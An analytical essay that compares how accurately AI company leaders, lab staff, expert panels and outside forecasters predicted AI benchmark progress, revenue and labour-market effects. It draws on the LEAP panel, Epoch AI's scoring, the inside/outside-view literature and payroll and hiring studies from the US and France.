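Many of these forecasts come from LEAP, a monthly panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also assessing his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
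| Longest task a model completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two test-score forecasts were well below the outcomes, although he had expected more than most of the panel.

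The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

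Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score to rise two points every year will badly underestimate one that doubles every year.

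Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

His rule of thumb is that anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That range allows for larger errors than his verdict of "slightly too optimistic" suggests, since 18 months is three times as long as six. A three-year forecast could mean up to four years if leaders are usually up to a year late, or up to nine if they are late by up to a factor of three. Eighteen months of results aren't enough to tell which, because the longer forecasts haven't come due.

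Leaders also choose which predictions to make and how to word them, while everyone on the panel answers the same questions with numbers. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In December 2027, a generous judge and a strict one could disagree about whether the same models fit that description.

### Do lab staff forecast differently?

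Executives are a small and unusual group of insiders. LEAP also includes ordinary staff, and when the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, it found no systematic difference between them. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. The institute suggested that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than other experts do.

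This comparison casts less doubt on an insider advantage than it seems to. Only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and including the other 56 could have hidden a real difference between those 20 and outsiders. Even those 20 may not all have used unreleased models.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reached a similar result with a more demanding survey, which took people about eight hours. They recruited 27 AI industry professionals from companies that develop or apply frontier models, along with 69 economists, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. Among the AI experts, the middle half of estimates for the probability of slow progress by 2030 ranged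 from 16.5% to 60%. But most of the results combine industry staff with policy researchers, so the study provides little evidence about industry staff alone.

Both panels show how much the choice of insider matters. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasted the bold timelines of Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk with the forecast of its median expert, who expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Outsiders may be wrong to assume that the chief executives' views are typical of their staff.

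The panel has underestimated progress in AI capabilities. In mid-2025, only 23% of experts thought AI would have nearly solved FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a score of 14% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026, and 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had collectively solved three already. The jump was therefore smaller than the percentages make it look, but the forecast was still far too low.

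The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panelists who took part in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 now expect AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040. Superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did, and the public's estimates hardly changed. On one question, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. They predicted that models would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts predicted 2030.

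The panel's 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 doesn't measure the same thing as Amodei's forecasts. The question asked experts to predict what panelists would conclude in 2030, but the institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by then, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and find new cures for cancer. The institute corrected its wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected.

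### Outsiders who got the test scores right

A group without special access was much better at predicting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Many were fairly junior in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a set of machine-learning research problems, they predicted 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. They predicted 62% on a hacking test, but the result was 82%, and their forecast for a test of fixing software bugs was somewhat too high.

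These people shared many of the beliefs common in the labs but had mostly public information. Their success suggests that people could forecast the benchmark results of 2025 by trusting that the recent trend would continue, without access to an unreleased model.

They did worse at predicting revenue and public concern. They expected the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. So knowing how accurately someone predicted next year's scores was little help in judging whether their view of the next decade was right.

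### Scoring single claims

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. That seems fair for programmers in general, but it is less clear for Anthropic, which said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged. That may or may not mean 90%. If it does, the forecast came true there within about 17 months, inside Todd's range of six to 18 months. Amodei may have been describing what he expected at his own company and assuming that everyone else would soon follow.

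AI Forecast Ledger rates AI forecasts more harshly than Todd does. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, and it marks a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. Altman's miss is also debatable, because Anthropic's engineers were already handing a good deal of work to coding agents in August 2025.

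A forecaster's predicted date can also slip as time passes. A reader of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that Amodei had predicted something like human-level AI in two to three years, and 20 months later still said it was two to three years away. The reader compared this with Musk's promises of self-driving cars. A slipping date is a good reason to distrust a forecaster's timing, but the surveys the reader preferred have not done well either. In one, the median superforecaster did not give even odds of human-level AI until 2081.

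OpenAI's build-up to GPT-5 is harder to score. When the company released the model in August 2025, Altman said it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject, an impression that no test can contradict. Outsiders could, however, measure the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, with models perhaps managing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. He found instead that this time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, and that GPT-5 brought no very large jump.

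People who expected GPT-5 to be a leap because of OpenAI's publicity were wrong, but those who then concluded that progress was stalling made a worse mistake, as the following year showed. If Buck is right that OpenAI's staff already knew the limits of training models on long tasks, some insiders' view was more accurate than the publicity.

Some of Anthropic's April 2026 security claims for Claude Mythos Preview have held up better than others. The reported vulnerabilities that outsiders could check were real, but the security company AISLE found many of the same ones with much smaller models, which counts against the idea that only a model like Mythos could find them. The claimed 72% success rate against Firefox has held up worst, because it depended on a weakened copy of the browser and on two bugs that Firefox's developers had already fixed.

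Anthropic was right that the bugs existed, but its most quotable number gave a poor idea of the danger to an ordinary Firefox user. On general software work, an outside test confirmed that Mythos was a large advance. In April, the best model on METR's list could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added Mythos on 8 May at 3.1 hours. Experts on the panel had just forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

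Insiders have also misjudged things that early access to a model doesn't reveal, such as what the public will like or what a competitor has built. OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. DeepSeek V3 surprised people at the leading American labs, who knew no more about a Chinese rival's training runs than other experts did.

### The inside view and the outside view

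*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, 1993) describes a general reason people misjudge their own projects. Someone taking the inside view imagines the project's steps to completion and adds up the time, while someone taking the outside view asks how long similar projects took and pays little attention to the details of this one.

Kahneman's own example was a team writing a school course on decision-making. Its members estimated they needed 18 to 30 months. He then asked one of them, an expert on such courses, how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Yet his own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

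The expert had the right information but didn't use it until someone asked a different question. A lab researcher with a plan for the next model may be in the same position, because the plan only has steps for problems people have already thought of.

In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. Students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days and took about 55. Observers paid more attention to a person's past delays, but they tended to overestimate how long the person would take.

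Todd's results look similar. Company leaders, who are doing the work, predicted dates that were somewhat too early, while the people watching them predicted dates that were too late. The cause may be different, since leaders also have commercial reasons to name an early date. But the similarity suggests that outsiders are right to expect delays in a lab's own schedule, though they may still overestimate them.

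The outside view is also difficult to apply, because forecasters must choose what to compare AI with. They could extend the trend in time horizons since 2019, extend the faster one since 2024, or look at how quickly earlier technologies spread. These are all outside views, but they give very different answers. Todd made his halfway guesses because he didn't know which trend to use, and inside information might have helped him choose.

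### Why fast progress flatters optimists

A period of fast progress can't show that company leaders did best because they knew the most, since anyone who expected a lot would have done well.

Suppose a test score has been rising by 10 points a year. A cautious forecaster always predicts another 10. An optimist knows nothing more, but always adds half and predicts 15. An insider has seen the next model and predicts 17 in a year when the true rise is 16, and 9 in a year when it is 8. Their errors, in points, are:

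| Forecaster | Fast year (rise of 16) | Slow year (rise of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 2 |
| Optimist | 1 | 7 |
| Insider | 1 | 1 |

After the fast year, nobody can tell the optimist from the insider. More fast years won't help. If the old trend is t and the true rise is g, the optimist beats the cautious forecaster whenever

g > 1.25t.

Progress in 2025 was well above that line. Time horizons doubled every 135 days instead of every 210, so they grew about 1.56 times as fast as before. An outsider who mechanically added half to the historical growth rate would have been almost exactly right.

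Scoring more questions of the same kind doesn't help much either. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores and time horizons all rose quickly because models in general improved quickly. A forecaster who was right about all three was perhaps right only about the overall pace of improvement.

The best available check on past judgements comes from a 2022 tournament that asked about several fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of its questions. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. For AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Taken alone, the AI questions would suggest that the experts knew something the superforecasters didn't.

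But experts on climate technology were also more hopeful than superforecasters, and there the hope was misplaced:

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This is what we might expect if specialists tended to predict large advances in their own field, whether or not any were coming. It makes the AI experts' lead on AI much less impressive, though they may still have had some insight, since they were different people from the climate experts and two questions are a very small sample. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

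### The forecasters who changed their minds twice

The AI Futures Project is an example of how inside evidence can affect an outsider's forecast. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, but it lengthened its forecasts late that year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists the project's December update next to a headline about a leading expert who had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

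By August 2026 the most aggressive of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. By this Lifland and colleagues mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of the authors expected it in 2027. They tried several methods, including these:

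| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's findings | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues worried that the staff's own reports would be too optimistic, but those reports gave the latest date. This counts against the suspicion that Lifland and colleagues simply believed the insiders' boasts. A more serious worry is that much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. If the company is unusual, or if METR misread its records, several of the methods could be wrong at once.

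The change of mind also shows that a careful outside model can be far off, since their model had implied that so large a speedup by November was very unlikely. By METR's figures, AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario, so on this measure their first forecast was more accurate than the revised one.

The scenario's accuracy varies on other measures. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the speed it predicted, and he counts it among the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated how much AI companies would earn, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest one in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But it greatly overestimated how well models would handle ordinary work inside the labs. Naam calculates that it implied models could complete tasks, at an 80% success rate, more than 100 times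 as long as those they were handling in data from OpenAI and Google.

It is too early to tell whether the November forecast is right. The forecast shows that evidence from inside a lab can persuade outsiders, but not that the insiders are right about the future. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the late-2025 forecasts of longer timelines will look more accurate than they do now.

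### Questions that would separate insight from optimism

An insider's correct warning that a method was about to stop working would be especially good evidence of inside knowledge, because optimism would not explain it. OpenAI's staff may have been able to give such a warning about reinforcement learning in 2025, but nobody recorded their forecasts in a form that outsiders could score.

Comparisons are useful for a similar reason. Someone who adds half to every trend can't say whether the next model will improve more at mathematics or at using a web browser, or which of two labs will have the better model in March. Staff who have watched both abilities develop should have a good idea which will improve more.

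Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for more than two months before METR published the model's time horizon. If some of them and a group of outside forecasters had written down sealed estimates of that figure in March, comparing the two sets would have shown how much those weeks of use improved the staff's estimates. The same could be done with any new model, with little effort and without revealing anything before the release.

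A stronger version would ask staff at two companies to forecast both companies' next models. Suppose Anthropic's staff miss by two points on their own model and by six on OpenAI's, while OpenAI's staff do the reverse. Access would be the natural explanation, since both groups have the same kind of job and much the same view of AI. If both groups instead guessed five points too high on both models, optimism would explain the errors. LEAP already includes staff from both companies, but it has only 20 members from leading AI companies, about four per company, which is too few for a reliable answer.

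## Can someone who sees the model foresee its effect on the economy?

Sealed forecasts would show whether early access helps people predict a model's test scores. The model's effect on the economy is harder to predict because it depends on what the model can do, how many organisations use it and for how much of their work, and how much of the work AI doesn't speed up. Insiders mainly observe what the model can do. This limit on what they see is the outsiders' best argument, because it applies even to insiders who are honest and understand the model perfectly.

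### Ability and adoption

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate inventing new methods from building products, and both from diffusion, in which people take up the products and adapt their work to them. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan gave language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. He added that tests of a model don't show whether products are useful.

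New methods, products and adoption each move at their own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor think that where mistakes have serious consequences, adoption lags decades behind what AI can do, because organisations and regulators can change only so fast. A researcher at Anthropic sees new methods before anyone else and some products early, but has no special insight into how a hospital or a court will change.

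Interest in the essay surged after many people found GPT-5 disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone GPT-5 had won over to their thesis might not quite understand it. Their argument is mostly about what happens after a model exists, so a single model, whether weak or astonishing, is hardly evidence for or against it. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to find, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that proof without changing their forecast for hospitals. They called their worldview "almost tautological", and said it was worth stating because people who expect superintelligence hold a contrary one. Settling the matter therefore takes evidence about adoption and jobs, to which news about models can add little.

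A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because we would expect a slow start both from a technology that stays slow and from one that later speeds up.

### How factories adopted the electric motor

The best-known evidence for slow adoption comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1990 he pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened a power station in New York. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

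In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. This saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still ran, and engineers had to learn how to design the new kind. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

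An engineer who tested motors for Edison in the 1880s would have known better than almost anyone how good they were. But he could not have learned from the tests that most of the benefit required a different kind of factory, or how long owners would take to build one.

The comparison has limits, because a company can start using a language model in an afternoon without rebuilding anything. Genre and Parpais (2026), writing for the Banque de France, analysed a survey of about 7,000 firms from February to April 2026. They found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The share was 64% among the smallest of these firms and 83% among those with at least 1,000 staff.

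However, many of these firms may have adopted AI without reorganising their work. They used it mainly in support functions, and only 31% of the firms using AI, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. The main obstacle to using it more, for 38%, was a lack of things to use it for. Genre and Parpais conclude that the challenge now is less to adopt AI than to use it to make lasting improvements to a firm's organisation and performance.

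### What a tenfold speedup does to a whole job

Suppose AI does 30% of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Out of ten hours of work, three hours shrink to 18 minutes, but the other seven remain. The work now takes 7.3 hours, so the whole job goes only about 1.37 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the job by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

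| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

When AI can do only 30% of a job, making the model much faster hardly helps. Even if it did its part instantly, the whole job would go at most 1.43 times as fast. Doubling the share of the job that AI can do to 60% helps far more than added speed. Lab staff can measure how fast a model does a task, but they have to guess what share of a nurse's or a loan officer's day such tasks take up, which nurses and loan officers know from their work.

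Insiders can rightly reply that a better model also takes on tasks that earlier models couldn't do, which raises the share, and that the people testing it are the first to see which tasks those are. If a lab researcher finds that the next model can settle a whole insurance claim instead of drafting one letter, the researcher knows something that an economist with last year's list of tasks doesn't. But the researcher still has to find out how many claims are like the ones in the test, and whether an insurer may legally let a model settle them.

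Partial adoption reduces the effect further. If only half the people in the job use AI, average output in the job rises by about 18% instead of 37%. We also can't predict employment from a gain in output alone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that when workers become more productive, a firm may employ fewer people or more, depending partly on how much extra output customers want.

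### Why labs are unusual employers

AI labs belong near the bottom of the table because so much of their work is software. An engineer can often check code by running it, whereas a lawyer may discover a mistake in a contract only when somebody sues. A lab can give its staff more computing power than most customers can afford. Its staff also chose to work on AI, and when a model fails, they can ask the people who trained it what went wrong. A hospital has few of these advantages and needs consent from regulators, insurers and patients for many changes.

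Employers also differ greatly in how they use AI. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* compares typical business customers with those at the 95th percentile of use. In April 2025 the heavy users generated twice as much AI output per worker as the typical ones, and a year later 3.5 times as much. They also sent 16 times as many messages per worker to Codex. Differences in the number of messages accounted for only 36% of the overall gap, and most of the rest came from longer and more complex work.

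Output here means the amount of text the models produced, which OpenAI acknowledges is not a direct measure of business value. OpenAI also sells AI, so it has a reason to present heavy use as success. But the widening gap suggests that the most advanced users' experience is a poor guide to a typical firm's, and a lab's own staff are probably less typical than any of these customers.

One of OpenAI's success stories shows how a large speedup in one task can bring much smaller gains overall. With Codex, Cisco fixed software defects at 10 to 15 times its earlier rate, but it cut the time needed to build its software by only about 20%. It also saved more than 1,500 engineering hours a month, which is the working time of nine or ten people in an engineering organisation that OpenAI describes as large. Someone who had watched only the defects being fixed would have expected a much larger overall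 gain.

OpenAI's figures also weaken the claim that insiders see only what a model can do. The company can watch thousands of workplaces adopt its products, which no outside economist can do, so its executives may know more than anyone about how businesses use AI. But its data cover only its own products and don't show whether a customer then hired fewer people, cut its prices or made more money.

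### What payrolls and hiring records show

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who found no widespread loss of jobs. They used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% at these firms overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

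Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. In the data for July 2025, this gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The change among young workers came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them, rather than from more of them leaving.

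*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar pattern. It combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. It covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account the need for expertise, physical presence and human contact. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* lists translators, journalists and word-processing operators among the most exposed.

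| Change since November 2022 | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| French permanent hires, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| French departures from permanent jobs, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |

In France, the fall in hiring amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people in the exposed occupations. But young people already in those jobs also left them less often. Firms that lose fewer people need fewer replacements, so part of the fall in hiring may reflect lower turnover rather than AI doing the work. The fall in hiring could also have led people to stay, because they saw fewer openings elsewhere. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

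In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI, compared total white-collar employment with its 2005–19 growth trend. They found 31.9 million jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if that trend had continued, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the shortfall came from hires that firms never made.

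This evidence for an effect of AI is weaker than the Stanford data, because anything that pushed employment off its old trend counts towards the 1.5 million. The report mentions high interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. In April 2023 ChatGPT was also only five months old, so companies had had very little time to reorganise around it. RAISE US isn't entirely an outsider, since its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). As a group that retrains workers, it also has some reason to stress how many will need retraining.

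### Where the studies disagree

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports. That would suggest a general cause, such as a weak economy. Hiring fell in less exposed jobs in France too, but by much less than in exposed ones. Canada's employers may have adopted AI differently, or the American and French gaps may have causes that Canada doesn't share.

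Remote work is one possible explanation, since it may make firms less willing to take on young people who need training. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) covers research making this argument. The Stanford gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work, and also when they allowed for interest rates and left out technology companies. It shrank when they allowed for differences in education between occupations. That could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it does the kind of work they learned from books.

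The Stanford researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to assist with tasks. A general slowdown would not obviously produce that difference.

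The studies also disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had changed how many young people they employed but not their base pay. Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, so they could easily have missed a fall in employment among the youngest workers, but this doesn't explain the disagreement over wages.

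Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* that employment and sales rose at individual French firms after they adopted AI. Employment grew when firms used AI for some purposes, such as computer security, and shrank when they used it for others, such as administration. These results are hard to interpret because firms that are already doing well may be more likely to buy AI. A firm can also grow by taking customers from a rival that then lays people off.

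Even the two American counts of office work seem inconsistent at first. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose in the Stanford data, while Burning Glass found white-collar employment falling. The Stanford sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which tend to grow faster than average, so it is better for comparing groups of workers than for estimating the national total. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the net effect on employment as still uncertain.

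Together, these studies are strong evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, and moderate evidence that it had begun to reduce openings for young people in some occupations. The second finding partly supports Dario Amodei, an insider who in May 2025 singled out entry-level white-collar jobs as in danger, although he warned of a far larger loss than anyone has measured.

### What the data may miss

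An insider can accept all these numbers and still expect a much larger effect. The French hiring records end in March 2026, before any customer had Claude Mythos Preview, and the study appeared in October. At the recent rate of doubling, time horizons more than tripled between March and October. The Stanford data were only about two months old when published, but employers take time to react, so hiring in June probably reflected what managers had seen of older models.

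The exposure ratings are also old, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied mainly on ratings by GPT-4, a model from 2023. If newer models can do work that GPT-4 rated as safe, AI may also be reducing employment in the comparison group, and the 19% gap would understate its effect. The researchers got similar results, however, with several other measures of exposure. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that official statistics can miss some of the new jobs a technology creates, which could make AI's effect on employment look worse than it is.

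Labour data may also give little warning of a sudden change. A company that uses AI for nine tenths of its translation may keep its translators to check the results. Once managers trust the model's work unchecked, they can cut all of those jobs in a single budget round, even if the model has improved only slightly. Someone testing the next model might foresee the cuts, whereas payroll data would show them only afterwards. But employment would fall suddenly across the economy only if managers at different companies reached that point at about the same time. Different customers, contracts and laws would tend to spread the cuts over a longer period.

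The insiders' most important reply is that if AI is making models improve twice as fast, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, the speed at which earlier technologies spread may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Suppose a model that can run a hospital's admissions is four years of research away, and hospitals then need eight years to adopt it. Doubling the pace of research shortens the wait only from 12 years to ten, so even an insider who was exactly right about research would have a small effect to report. But if better models also halve the time hospitals need, for instance by connecting themselves to old software and training the staff, the wait falls to six years.

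The two sides disagree mainly about whether more capable AI will be adopted faster, and neither has much direct evidence. Electric motors could not redesign factories, so the history of electrification can't rule out that AI will help firms adopt it. Businesses have also bought AI faster than most outsiders expected, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' year-end forecast by July. But the French survey found that many firms with AI had seen no gains from it. The heaviest users are also pulling far ahead of firms that can buy the same models, which suggests that access to a capable model is not enough to produce large gains. French firms expect AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, by more than it has so far but by much less than the boldest insiders predict.

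Lab staff can help show what is technically possible, but predicting when mass job losses will occur also requires an assumption about adoption, which using the model doesn't provide. In September 2026 Anthropic described three levels of disruption to the US job market. The headline figure, in Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, was the loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years. Applied to the 31.9 million jobs that Burning Glass counted, that would be about 1.6 million a year. The decline since April 2023 has been about 200,000 a year, from all causes. Losses would have to speed up about eightfold, and at that rate monthly payroll records would probably show the change well before the four years ended.

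## How much should an insider's word change an outsider's mind?

Payroll records and test results will eventually settle some of these disagreements. Until then, outsiders have to decide how far to believe people who know more than they do. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice with no time to become an expert can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other. A newspaper reader faces this problem when one AI researcher says a model has made staff four times as productive and another says 1.55 times.

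### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman's novice can use the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests and their track records.

Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because they don't know whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But they can watch how experts handle each other's objections. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, polished answers are a weaker sign, since a skilled debater can give them without knowing much.

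This method works badly with lab staff, who may have a good answer that their company won't let them give. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the model behind its estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take a fortyfold uplift. If the company never does, readers can't tell whether the model is weak or only confidential. Arguments based on public numbers are easier to assess. Kwa listed the assumptions behind his estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, so a reader can reject one and see how the estimate changes. He also disclosed that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second person had.

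Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have learned the methods and basic facts that the examiners accept. A job at OpenAI is a credential of this kind. It shows that good engineers thought someone would be good at building models, but it is weak evidence that the person can predict unemployment. Economists' credentials don't guarantee good judgement about AI either. In the 2025 trial with open-source developers, the economists overestimated the time saved by more than the developers did.

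Novices can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than anything else. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the company-funded reports were wrong, since companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising. An AI lab could similarly mislead people by running honest tests and publicising only the flattering ones.

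A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to detect. Goldman describes research communities that habitually exaggerate their findings to outsiders because they need funding. If AI labs do this, someone who checks an OpenAI employee's optimism by asking a friend at Anthropic will learn little.

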